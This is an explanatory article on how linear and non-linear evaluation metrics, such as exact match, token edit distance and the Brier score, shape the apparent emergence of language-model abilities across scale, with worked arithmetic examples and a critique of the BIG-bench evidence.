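# Linear and non-linear metrics in the evaluation of language models across scale

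## What makes a metric linear or non-linear?

Researchers test a language model by giving it tasks with known answers and scoring its output with a rule called a metric. A metric is linear if the score changes in proportion to some underlying quantity, usually the model's error rate per token (a small unit of text). It is non-linear if equal improvements in that quantity produce unequal changes in the score. The distinction matters most when researchers compare small models with large ones, because the same outputs can show gradual improvement under one metric and an abrupt jump under another.

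The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 when asked for 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. Exact match awards 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise, so the model gets 0, as it would for a blank answer. Token edit distance is the number of units one must insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the target, so lower is better. Here it is 1, because replacing the first 2 with a 9 corrects the answer. Neither metric measures the size of the numerical error. The survey points out that 2724 is off by 7000, but an answer of 9725, which is off by 1, would get the same two scores.

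### Tokens, probabilities and loss

The units are tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or digits, depending on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) lists Google's PaLM and Meta's early Llama models among those that give every digit its own token, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split a long number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. The target 9724 is then four tokens for Llama and two for GPT-4 (972 and 4). An answer of 2774 has two wrong digits, which count as two edits under the first scheme and one under the second. Token edit distances from models with different tokenizers are therefore comparable only if the evaluator retokenizes all the outputs in the same way.

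A model generates each token by first assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Suppose that in the sum above, with single digits as tokens, the model gives the correct first digit, 9, a probability of 0.4 and the wrong digit 2 a probability of 0.5, and gives each of the three remaining correct digits 0.9, whatever it wrote first. Under greedy decoding, the model emits its most probable token at each step, so it answers 2724 every time. Under sampling, it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it answers 9724 in about 29% of attempts (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.29).

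The per-token error rate is the probability that the model gets one token of the target wrong. In this example, with sampling, the rate is 0.6 for the first digit and 0.1 for each of the other three, an average of 0.225.

Cross-entropy loss expresses the same probabilities on a logarithmic scale. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. In the example, this is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 for the first digit and −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 for each of the others, or 0.31 on average. A model that put probability 1 on every correct token would have a loss of 0. A token's probability can be recovered from its loss as exp(−loss).

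Log-likelihood is a closely related metric. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the sum of the log-probabilities of the target's tokens, each given the question and the target tokens before it. For 9724 the sum is about −1.23, and values closer to 0 are better.

### Scale and emergent abilities

Scale is the size of a model or of its training run. Researchers measure it in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), training data, or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). These usually rise together, but not always. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that the model Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of the model Gopher for similar training compute. A scaling curve plots performance against scale.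 The horizontal axis, which shows scale, is usually logarithmic, so equal steps along it multiply scale by the same factor.

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a scaling curve, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. Random guessing scores 25% on a four-option test and practically zero on a four-digit sum. According to Wei and colleagues, nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

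*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes most reported cases of emergence to the choice of metric. It reduces the definition of emergence to two properties. Sharpness is a seemingly instantaneous transition from absent to present, and unpredictability means that nobody foresaw the scale at which the transition happens. The two need to be checked separately, because a curve can rise sharply at a scale someone forecast, and a gradual curve can still end up somewhere unexpected.

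"Emergent" has other meanings. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports several from the literature, including a property that a model shows without explicit training for it and a property that the model learned from its pre-training data. Neither involves a jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, keep the jump but put pre-training loss on the horizontal axis, calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The argument about metrics concerns the 2022 definition, which is still the common one. Berti and colleagues find it the most used in academic work, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from it, while noting that others contest the suddenness.

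### Linear in what?

A score is linear only with respect to something, and Schaeffer and colleagues chose the per-token error rate. Write ε for that rate and L for the number of tokens in the target. The expected number of wrong tokens is the sum of the error probabilities at each position, which comes to

expected wrong tokens = L × ε

or 4 × 0.225 = 0.9 in the example. On a four-token answer, every reduction of 0.1 in ε saves 0.4 expected edits. It makes no difference whether ε falls from 0.5 to 0.4 or from 0.2 to 0.1.

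Exact match needs all the tokens to be right at once. If every token has the same error rate and the errors are independent of one another,

expected exact match = (1 − ε)^L

With four tokens, reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the score from 6% to 13%, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the score from 41% to 66%. The improvement per token is the same in both cases, but the gain in score is more than three times as large in the second. This non-linearity can make steady progress look sudden.

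Both formulas are approximations, but the second is rougher. The sum of wrong tokens holds even if errors at different positions depend on each other. The power formula assumes that errors are independent and the error rate is constant, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede that both assumptions are false of real models. In the worked example, the average error rate of 0.225 would give 0.775^4 ≈ 0.36, but the true figure is 0.29, because using the average underestimates how much one hard digit lowers the product.

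Token edit distance has a complication of its own, since it is not quite a count of wrong positions. If the model drops the first digit and answers 724, every position is wrong, and yet a single insertion repairs the answer. "Approximately linear" is the fair description, and it is the one that the 2023 paper uses. (A reader who checks the algebra should know that the paper's appendix prints the expected distance as L(1 − ε), although ε there stands for the error probability. The main text has it the right way round.)

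Compute appears nowhere in these formulas. Imagine that every tenfold increase in training compute halved the per-token error rate, from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05. Expected edits on a four-token answer would go from 1.6 to 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, that is a curve that flattens out, and the metric behind it is perfectly linear. The model that Schaeffer and colleagues use for illustration has the same feature. They let the loss fall as a power of the number of parameters N,

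loss = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative

so that ε = 1 − exp(−(N/c)^α), which is not a straight line against N or against its logarithm. "Linear" describes the step from error rate to score. How the error rate itself falls with scale is a separate, empirical matter.

Whether a metric counts as linear can depend on the reference quantity. Under sampling, the expected exact match is the probability of the whole answer, so it is linear in that probability. For a one-token target, it equals 1 − ε and is also linear in the error rate ε. Log-likelihood averaged over tokens is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, as *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) states, so it is linear in the loss. But it is not linear in ε, because a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 adds 0.18 per token, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 0.12. Calling log-likelihood "a linear metric" is therefore ambiguous unless the reference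 quantity is named.

### Continuity is a different property

The literature tends to conflate linearity with continuity. The abstract of the 2023 paper contrasts "nonlinear or discontinuous" metrics with "linear or continuous" ones, which can make the two distinctions look like one. A metric is continuous if a small change in the model's probabilities produces a small change in the score, and discontinuous if the score changes abruptly when those probabilities cross a cutoff.

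Multiple-choice tests make the difference visible. In the usual procedure, which Biderman and colleagues set out, the evaluator computes the log-likelihood of each listed answer and counts the highest as the model's choice. (Longer answers add up more negative terms, so some evaluators first divide by the answer's length in tokens or bytes.) Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, write the scores for one question as a chain of transformations:

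- Raw probability of an option = exp(log-likelihood of that option).
- Correct-choice probability = raw probability of the correct option ÷ sum of the raw probabilities of all listed options.
- Multiple-choice accuracy = 1 if the correct option has the highest probability, 0 otherwise.
- Brier score = sum over the options of (outcome − rescaled probability)², where the outcome is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest.

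Suppose a model assigns a raw probability of 0.06 to the correct option, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 to three wrong ones, and the remaining 0.88 to text that is not among the options. The correct-choice probability is 0.06 ÷ 0.12 = 0.5, and the accuracy is 1. If the strongest wrong option rises from 0.03 to 0.07 and the other listed options stay the same, the log-likelihood of the correct option remains at about −2.81, the correct-choice probability falls to 0.375, and accuracy falls to 0. The entire drop in accuracy happens when the wrong option passes 0.06, so a change from 0.0599 to 0.0601 would have been enough to cause it.

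The Brier score is continuous, but it is quadratic rather than linear. With two options and a probability p on the correct one, the score is 2(1 − p)². Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.32, an improvement of 0.18, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 improves the score by 0.06. With more than two options, the score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. If the correct option gets 0.4, the score is 0.48 when three wrong options get 0.2 each and 0.72 when a single wrong option gets 0.6.

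*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) proposes a continuous counterpart to exact match, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. For the sum at the start, this is 0.92, the loss on the first digit. Small changes in the probabilities change the score only slightly, but improving the other three digits does not change it at all, so it is not proportional to the average loss or the average error rate.

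A linear metric can also change in steps. Under greedy decoding, the token edit distance in the example stays at 1 while the probability of 9 rises towards that of 2, and it falls to 0 once 9 becomes more likely. The distance is still proportional to the number of tokens the model gets wrong, but that number changes in steps. Averaging over many questions smooths the steps, because different questions cross their cutoffs at different scales. Any finite test still has a limited resolution, which is the smallest difference in score it can detect. With 100 questions, exact match changes in steps of one percentage point.

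### The six metrics compared

| Metric | Computed from | Continuous in the model's probabilities? | Linear in | Needs access to the probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The written output against the whole target | On average under sampling, yes; under greedy decoding, no | The probability of the whole answer, under sampling; the per-token error rate only if the target is one token long | No |
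| Token edit distance | The written output against the target, token by token | On average under sampling, yes; under greedy decoding, no | The per-token error rate, approximately | No |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Which listed option has the highest probability | No | The share of questions on which the correct option comes first, and no probability | Yes, unless the model writes out its choice |
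| Correct-choice probability | The raw probabilities of all listed options | Yes | The rescaled probability of the correct option, which it equals; not the raw one | Yes |
| Brier score | The rescaled probabilities of all listed options | Yes | Neither the error rate nor the correct-choice probability; it is quadratic in the rescaled probabilities | Usually |
| Log-likelihood | The probability of each target token, given those before it | Yes | The cross-entropy loss on the target | Yes |

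The last column often determines the choice of metric in practice. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes three ways to run the same benchmark: let the model write free text, have it assign probabilities to a correct option and several wrong ones, or have it assign a probability to the correct answer alone. Only the first can be run from the model's text output alone, and Biderman and colleagues report that many commercial interfaces do not expose log-probabilities. An outside evaluator of such a model can compute exact match and token edit distance but may be unable to compute log-likelihood.

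The Brier score is a partial exception, because an evaluator can estimate it from sampled answers without seeing the model's probabilities. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) writes the score as 2P(y) − ΣP(x)², where y is the correct answer and the sum runs over all possible answers. This equals 1 minus the version above, so higher is better. To estimate it, the evaluator samples two answers to the same question, adds 1 for each that is correct, and subtracts 1 if the two are identical. A single pair gives a very noisy estimate, but the average over many pairs converges on the true score.

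## How can steady improvement look like a sudden jump?

Schaeffer and colleagues answer this question with a short derivation. In it, a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, and a jump appears only when a researcher converts the loss into a score.

### From loss to score

Researchers have repeatedly found scaling laws within families of models, in which test loss falls as a power of model size, data or compute. Under the power law from the previous section, loss = (N/c)^α, a tenfold increase in the number of parameters N multiplies the loss by 10^α, whatever the starting value of N. If α is −0.301, each tenfold increase halves the loss.

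The probability of a correct token is exp(−loss), which takes the place of 1 − ε in the earlier formulas. For an answer of L tokens, (1 − ε)^L becomes

exact match ≈ exp(−L × loss)

and L × ε becomes

edit distance ≈ L × (1 − exp(−loss))

Length is an exponent in the formula for exact match but a multiplier in the formula for edit distance. Zhao and Ren (2026) show in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that a small gain in q, the probability of a correct token, raises exact match by L × q^(L−1) times that gain, where L is the length in tokens. For five tokens, this multiplier is 0.008 at q = 0.2 and 3.3 at q = 0.9, so the same improvement per token raises exact match about 400 times as much for the better model.

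### A worked example

The table below applies these formulas to a hypothetical family in which the loss halves with each tenfold growth in size.

| Model size (smallest = 1) | Loss per token | Correct-token probability | Wrong tokens out of 5 | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20.2% | 3.99 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 44.9% | 2.75 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
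| 100 | 0.4 | 67.0% | 1.65 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 81.9% | 0.91 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 0.48 | 60.7% | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 0.24 | 77.9% | 60.7% |

The first tenfold step removes 1.24 wrong tokens, more than any later step, but raises exact match on five tokens by less than two percentage points. The step from 1,000 to 10,000 removes only 0.43 wrong tokens but raises exact match by 24 points. Someone who saw only the exact-match column would conclude that most of the progress came in the second half of the table, although most of the drop in edit distance came in the first.

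The ten-token column is the five-token column moved down one row. Doubling L while halving the loss leaves L × loss unchanged, so an answer twice as long needs a model ten times as large for the same score. Under a pure power law, a longer answer therefore shifts the curve of score against the logarithm of model size to the right without changing its shape. Zhao and Ren describe longer chains as having sharper thresholds, which is true when exact match is plotted against q. The same power formula, with task length in place of L, appears again in measuring how long a task a model can complete.

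The share of correct tokens, exp(−loss), is the exact-match formula with L = 1. In this derivation, edit distance therefore follows the same S-shaped curve as five-token exact match, but upside down and shifted to models about 200 times smaller. Edit distance starts improving sooner as models grow, but it too would have a flat stretch in a family of much smaller models.

The curve also rises fairly gradually. If the loss halves with each tenfold increase in model size, exact match takes about 4.4 such increases to climb from 10% to 90%, which means a model nearly 30,000 times larger. A Stanford reading group's March 2026 slides on Schaeffer and colleagues show that the curve can be "very discontinuous", but their example uses an exponent of 10. At that rate, doubling a model's size would divide its loss by about 1,000. Non-linearity by itself produces a slow start followed by a faster rise.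 The abrupt jumps in published charts also require either a task on which the loss falls unusually fast or a contribution from how the researchers sampled.

The formula also lets accuracy approach 100% as models grow. Zhao and Ren apply the power law only to the loss above a floor, which is the uncertainty that no amount of scale removes. The floor can be zero for an arithmetic sum, which has one right answer, but it is above zero when several continuations are reasonable. A floor of 0.1 per token would keep exact match on five tokens at or below 60.7%, however large the model.

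### Small tests turn low scores into zeros

The smallest model in the table gets a five-token answer right about 0.034% of the time, or once in about 3,000 questions. A test with 100 questions will record no correct answers about 97% of the time, and the model will then appear on a chart to be unable to do the task. Even a test with 3,000 questions will record none 37% of the time. An evaluator needs about 9,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

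Longer answers make this much worse, because doubling the length squares the success rate. On ten-token answers, the smallest model would average one success in about nine million questions.

Edit distance can distinguish small models better than exact match can on the same test. Schaeffer and colleagues put the resolution of an exact-match score at 1 divided by the number of questions, and that of the per-token error rate at 1 divided by the number of questions times L, since each question supplies L tokens to check. On 100 five-token questions, the gap between the two smallest models (an average of 3.99 against 2.75 wrong tokens per question) is nearly nine times its standard error if token errors are independent. Under exact match, the two models are expected to answer about 0 and 2 questions correctly, and the larger one will score zero in about 16% of tests.

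Researchers still use test sets of this size. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of how frontier models add long numbers, used 100 problems for each number length. Instead of writing more questions, researchers can sample many answers to each one, a method that matters most for forecasting.

### Gaps between model sizes

A curve can also look abrupt because nobody tested a model in the middle of the rise. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their experiments in March 2023, OpenAI offered four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model is 26 times the size of the second largest, while the second and third smallest are each only about four to five times the size of the model below them.

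Suppose that the smallest of these had a loss of 1.6 on some five-token task, and that the loss halved with every tenfold growth in size. (The next section covers the real GPT-3 results on arithmetic.) Exact match would be 0.03%, 0.5%, 3.7% and 29%. With 100 questions per model, a chart would show three points at or near zero and one far above them, as charts of published emergent abilities tend to do. The expected number of wrong tokens would be 3.99, 3.30, 2.41 and 1.09, with no such jump.

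In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, agrees that adding a single parameter to a model would hardly take it from 50% to 90%, and that a dense enough series of models might give a smooth curve. But he argues that performance would still be flat below some size and rise above it, and that nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part. This is correct for exact match on a small test, as the four hypothetical models show. However, the small models' losses may still provide evidence of the coming rise.

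### The horizontal axis

Some critics have blamed the logarithmic axis for the apparent jump, arguing that the curve would look smooth on a linear one. Wei replotted one of the 2022 charts on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also defends the logarithmic axis as the natural choice because developers increase model size by factors, as with Google's PaLM models, which had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

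The derivation shows how the shape of the exact-match curve depends on the axis. On a logarithmic axis, the curve bends upwards until it reaches 36.8%, then flattens. On a linear axis, with the loss halving at each tenfold step, it bends upwards only until about 1.3%, so almost all of the visible curve shows diminishing returns. The linear axis also makes the rise steeper and removes the long flat start before it, because the models of sizes 1 to 1,000 in the table occupy the first hundredth of the axis. Both plots are accurate, but the choice of axis cannot explain a difference between two metrics on the same chart, since they share the same axis.

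### When each question has a cutoff

Multiple-choice accuracy needs a separate explanation because the mark for each question flips from 0 to 1 at a cutoff, regardless of answer length. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, writes accuracy as the probability that a continuous underlying score exceeds a threshold. In this formulation, how sharply accuracy rises depends on how widely the questions differ.

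In this example, the underlying score is the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely incorrect option. The threshold is zero, so the model chooses the correct option when the margin is positive. Assume that the average margin grows by 1 with every tenfold increase in model size, and that the margins of individual questions are normally distributed around that average.

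| Average margin | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the standard deviation is 2 | 16% | 31% | 50% | 69% | 84% |
| Accuracy if the standard deviation is 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The underlying improvement is the same in both rows. Accuracy jumps only when the questions are so alike that they cross the threshold at nearly the same model size. The derivation by Schaeffer and colleagues meets this condition because it uses a single probability for each model size, with no differences between questions. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, and a model that knows nothing about a four-option test still ranks the correct option first about a quarter of the time. Attributing a jump in average accuracy over hundreds of questions to a discontinuous metric therefore also requires evidence that the margins were bunched together. The same applies to exact match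 under greedy decoding, where each question also switches between wrong and right at a cutoff.

Zhao points out that a mixture of questions can also produce a late rise without any bunching. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. If accuracy on the easy half falls from 60% to 50% to 40% over three model sizes while accuracy on the hard half rises from 10% to 20% to 30%, the overall score stays at 35%. If the next model scores 70% on the easy half and 40% on the hard half, the overall score jumps to 55%. Separate curves for the two halves would have shown accuracy on the hard half rising steadily across all four models.

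Averaging can also hide sudden changes in loss, which is a problem for the derivation. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracks the loss on individual answer tokens during training on a synthetic task. Each token's loss stays near the level of guessing, drops during a short window and then levels off. The drops happen at different times, so the summed loss follows a smooth curve. This result is about training time within one model, not differences between models, but it weakens the inference from a smooth average loss to smooth progress on each task. If the tokens that one task depends on are all learned together, the loss on that task can drop suddenly too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises across model sizes even in the probability of the correct token.

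### Do the assumptions hold?

The derivation assumes independent errors and a constant error rate, and both assumptions are known to be false. How much this matters depends on which quantity one puts into the formula.

The loss version needs neither assumption for a single question. Zhao and Ren define q as the probability of getting a step right given that all earlier steps were right, and these conditional probabilities multiply whether or not the errors are independent. In the 9724 example, the summed losses therefore give the true success rate of 29%, while the average error rate gave 36%.

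The formula underestimates exact match when it is applied to a loss averaged over questions of different difficulty. Suppose half the questions in a test with five-token answers have a loss of 0.1 per token and half have 1.5. The average is 0.8, for which the table gives an exact match of 1.8%. The actual figure is about 30%, nearly all of it from the easy half. Differences in difficulty make the real curve start earlier and rise more gradually than the formula predicts. Zhao and Ren warn of a similar error in the mathematics of repeated sampling and recommend separate estimates for each level of difficulty.

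Error rates also vary widely by digit position. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, to multiply numbers of three to five digits. Accuracy was above 95% on the first and last digits of the product but fell to about 10% in the middle. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the factors' leading digits narrow down the first, but the middle digits combine many partial products and carries. For a six-digit answer with four positions at 95% accuracy and two at 10%, the average is 67%. Raising that average to the sixth power gives an estimated 9% chance that the whole answer is correct, while multiplying the six actual rates gives 0.8%.

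Errors follow different patterns in different settings, and no single ε describes any of them well. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) prompted two Llama 2 models with 592 × 392, without first training them on multiplication. Both predicted the first digit confidently and correctly but got the last digit wrong, although it requires only 2 × 2. In one class of addition problems, with numbers split into groups of three digits from the left, Singh and Strouse found that every error had the fourth digit wrong and the first three right. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) report that when small Qwen models multiply, their wrong low-order digits mostly have the correct parity, while their wrong high-order digits tend to be off by one.

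The most direct test of independence comes from Bie and colleagues, who gave models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits to add. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88%, 63% and 92% of these three models' errors. One occurs at close carries, which are columns that add up to 9 or 10, when the model carries on a 9 or fails to carry on a 10. These errors look largely independent. If the model errs on each close carry with probability p, and a problem has n of them, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − p)^n. This is the formula for exact match, except that the exponent is the number of close carries, about one column in five of a random sum, instead of the number of tokens.

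The other mistake is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways, which can ruin the whole answer. Bie and colleagues found that edit distances had two peaks for most models, one at low distances, mostly from close carries, and one at high distances, mostly from misalignments. GPT-5, whose errors are mostly misalignments, did better on numbers whose length is a multiple of three, apparently because its tokenizer groups digits in threes. Its accuracy therefore does not fall steadily with length, as it would if the power formula held.

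The comparison between exact match and edit distance depends on whether errors cluster. With five tokens and a per-token error rate ε of 20%, independent errors give an exact match of 33%. If errors always affected all five tokens together, exact match would be 80%, or 1 − ε, and it would be as linear as edit distance. The case for edit distance is strongest when models make isolated errors. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found that when Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit. However, Llama 3 writes numbers up to 999 as one token, so an evaluator has to count wrong digits rather than wrong tokens to distinguish an answer with one wrong digit from an answer with three.

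### Sharp but predictable

Exact match can still be predicted from per-token loss. A forecaster who measured losses of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 on the three smallest models in the table could extend the trend to 0.05 for the largest and calculate an exact match of 77.9%, although the scores observed so far were 0.03%, 1.8% and 13.5%. The derivation explains why exact match rises sharply, but the rise is unpredictable only if the forecaster looks at exact-match scores alone or the per-token loss departs from its trend.

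Length makes the forecast more sensitive to errors in the predicted loss. If the largest model's loss turned out to be 0.06 instead of 0.05, exact match on five tokens would be 74% instead of 78%. On fifty tokens it would be 5% instead of 8%, more than a third below the forecast.

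## What happened when the same results were scored differently?

The derivation shows that a metric can make steady improvement look like a jump, but not that this happened in the published cases. Checking that requires keeping a model's outputs fixed and changing only the scoring rule. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with GPT-3 on arithmetic and with Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks. They also counted how often each metric had produced the published jumps on a large benchmark. Finally, they chose metrics that created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps.

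The language models in these experiments are old, so the results are evidence about metrics rather than about what current models can do. GPT-3 dates from May 2020, and its smaller versions could barely add four-digit numbers, while Bie and colleagues tested models from 2025 on sums with up to 100 digits.

### GPT-3 arithmetic

Earlier papers had presented arithmetic as a leading example of emergence. Wei and colleagues, for instance, reported that the ability to add and subtract three-digit numbers appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, and the ability to solve four- and five-digit problems at 175 billion. GPT-3 was also the only model family with reported jumps that outsiders could query.

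Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers. Every prompt included two solved examples. They collected answers under both greedy decoding and sampling, then scored the same answers by exact match and by token edit distance.

On targets of four or five digits, exact match stayed low for the smaller models and rose sharply for the larger ones. Edit distance on the same answers fell gradually as the models got larger. It also grew roughly in proportion to target length, as the formula L × ε predicts.

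The smaller models were getting closer to the right answers while their exact-match scores hardly changed. Four models, with a wide gap in size between the largest and the rest, are too few to show whether the improvement was smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues called it predictable because its shape resembled the one they had derived, but they did not use the three smaller models to forecast the score of the fourth.

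Schaeffer and colleagues next kept exact match but generated additional test problems. If small models score zero only because the test has too few problems, they should get some answers right on a larger one. On the larger test, all four models scored above chance on both tasks. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the target got longer, consistent with (1 − ε)^L.

This result is evidence against emergence under the strict definition, which requires the ability to be absent in smaller models. It is weaker evidence against emergence under a looser definition. A model can beat chance on four-digit sums with only a handful of correct answers, but a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is still useless for addition. A rise from 0.1% to 30% is also still steep on a linear axis.

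In their results on length, Schaeffer and colleagues plotted targets from one digit upwards, but the sum of two four-digit numbers always has four or five digits. The shorter targets must therefore come from smaller numbers or from parts of answers. If they come from smaller numbers, the problems are also easier because they involve fewer carries, and difficulty explains some of the fall in accuracy with length.

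### BIG-bench and the emergence score

Most of the published claims of emergence came from other models, whose outputs were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues had to use published scores from BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed its 204 tasks, and human experts checked the tasks and provided a baseline. The subjects include linguistics, mathematics, physics, social bias and software development. Each task has one preferred metric, and the benchmark has 39 such metrics in total.

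Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if an ability really appears suddenly, it should do so under every reasonable metric. If the metric is responsible, the jumps should be concentrated under a few non-linear or discontinuous ones. To find candidate jumps, they borrowed a formula from the creators of BIG-bench, which takes the scores of a model family in order of size:

emergence score = sign × (highest score − lowest score) ÷ √(median of the squared changes between neighbouring models)

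The sign is positive if the highest score belongs to a larger model than the lowest score, and negative if performance got worse with size. The denominator is roughly the size of a typical step from one model size to the next. A model family that makes most of its progress in one step has a high emergence score because its total rise is many times the typical step.

The table applies the formula to hypothetical curves, including the two model families from the previous section. Edit distance has a minus sign here so that higher is better.

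| Curve | Emergence score |
|---|---|
| Straight line through 4 models | 3 |
| Straight line through 12 models | 11 |
| 4 models with the sizes of GPT-3, edit distance | 3.3 |
| 4 models with the sizes of GPT-3, exact match | 8.9 |
| 6 models, each ten times larger than the last, edit distance | 5.0 |
| 6 models, each ten times larger than the last, exact match | 4.5 |
| 11 models that fluctuate by 0.1 points, then a twelfth 30 points higher | about 300 |

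The emergence score depends on which models the researchers tested as well as on the metric. Exact match has a much higher emergence score than edit distance with the unevenly spaced GPT-3 sizes, but a slightly lower one with six evenly spaced models, although both model families follow the same underlying law. Even a straight line gets a higher emergence score when it passes through more models. The emergence score also rises steeply when the small models' results are nearly identical. Schaeffer and colleagues treat a high value as only a sign of possible emergence.

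They found such signs under at most 5 of the 39 metrics, including exact match, multiple-choice accuracy and ROUGE-L-Sum. ROUGE-L-Sum measures the longest sequences of words that an answer shares with one or more reference texts. In their simulations, it fell sharply when the per-token error rate rose slightly, for example from 0.05 to 0.1.

Because the emergence score is only suggestive, Schaeffer and colleagues also used labels assigned by hand by Wei and colleagues, who had gone through 210 BIG-bench tasks and marked those that met their definition of emergence. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that deciding whether a score is near random is a matter of judgement, so two of them worked together and kept only the labels on which they confidently agreed. Wei published the resulting list of 67 BIG-bench tasks separately, in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. It gives the model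 at which each ability first appeared. For example, modified arithmetic appeared with the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, and 25 tasks appeared only with the largest PaLM model, at 540 billion parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the hand-labelled cases under only 4 of the 39 metrics. Multiple-choice accuracy and exact match accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

### Is 92% more than one would expect?

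The paper's best-known number, the 92% figure, means little without a base rate. If nine tenths of all BIG-bench tasks used those two metrics, about nine tenths of the emergent tasks would too, even if the choice of metric had nothing to do with emergence.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected BIG-bench results for a different purpose in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, but their data provide a rough base rate. Each record is the score of one model on one task with a given number of solved examples in the prompt. While cleaning the data, they kept only records whose preferred metric was exact match, multiple-choice accuracy or ROUGE-L-Sum, which were 93% of those remaining at that point.

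With a base rate of 93%, we would expect about 62 of the 67 emergent tasks on Wei's list to use these three metrics even if emergence were unrelated to the metric. The reported share, more than 92%, is at least 62 tasks. On these numbers, the jumps are distributed across metrics much as the benchmark's tasks are.

Two flaws in the comparison make the base rate look too high. It covers three metrics, while the 92% covers two, and Ye and colleagues had already removed the tasks that run as programs instead of fixed lists of questions. Those tasks are likely to use less common metrics. Counting records instead of tasks could also distort the base rate in either direction, because a task with many subtasks supplies many records. If the true base rate for the two metrics were 80%, one would expect about 54 emergent tasks under them, and the observed 62 would be a noticeable excess. A count of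 tasks for the two metrics alone would give the correct base rate. Without that count, the 92% is weak evidence that the metric causes the jump.

The finding that at least 34 of the 39 metrics show no sign of emergence has a similar problem. If fewer than one record in ten used anything but the three common metrics, there were few chances to see a jump on the other 36. At least seven of those 36 are scores for bias or stereotypes, which do not measure an ability. Another five are four versions of accuracy and BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that Schaeffer and colleagues describe as sharp. Metrics of this kind should produce emergence. But at most five of the 39 metrics showed signs of it, and three of those were the common ones, so at least three of these other five showed none, probably because few tasks used them.

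Schaeffer and colleagues reply in advance that BIG-bench often scores a task with several metrics, so the absence of jumps under the others is informative. That would be a good argument if they had compared several metrics on each task. But their count covers preferred metrics, of which each task has only one, and Wei's list names no metrics at all. (With so many combinations of task, metric and model family, a few high emergence scores would also arise by chance.)

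### LaMDA under the Brier score

Rescoring the same tasks avoids the base-rate problem. BIG-bench includes the outputs of LaMDA, a family of Google models with 2 million to 137 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues picked tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped, and when they scored those tasks again with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

This rescoring is stronger evidence than the counts, because the models, questions and outputs are the same and only the metric differs. But the sample is small. Wei's list has 67 tasks, and Du and colleagues, who dispute the conclusion, point out that the rescoring covered four, with two, two, four and five options per question.

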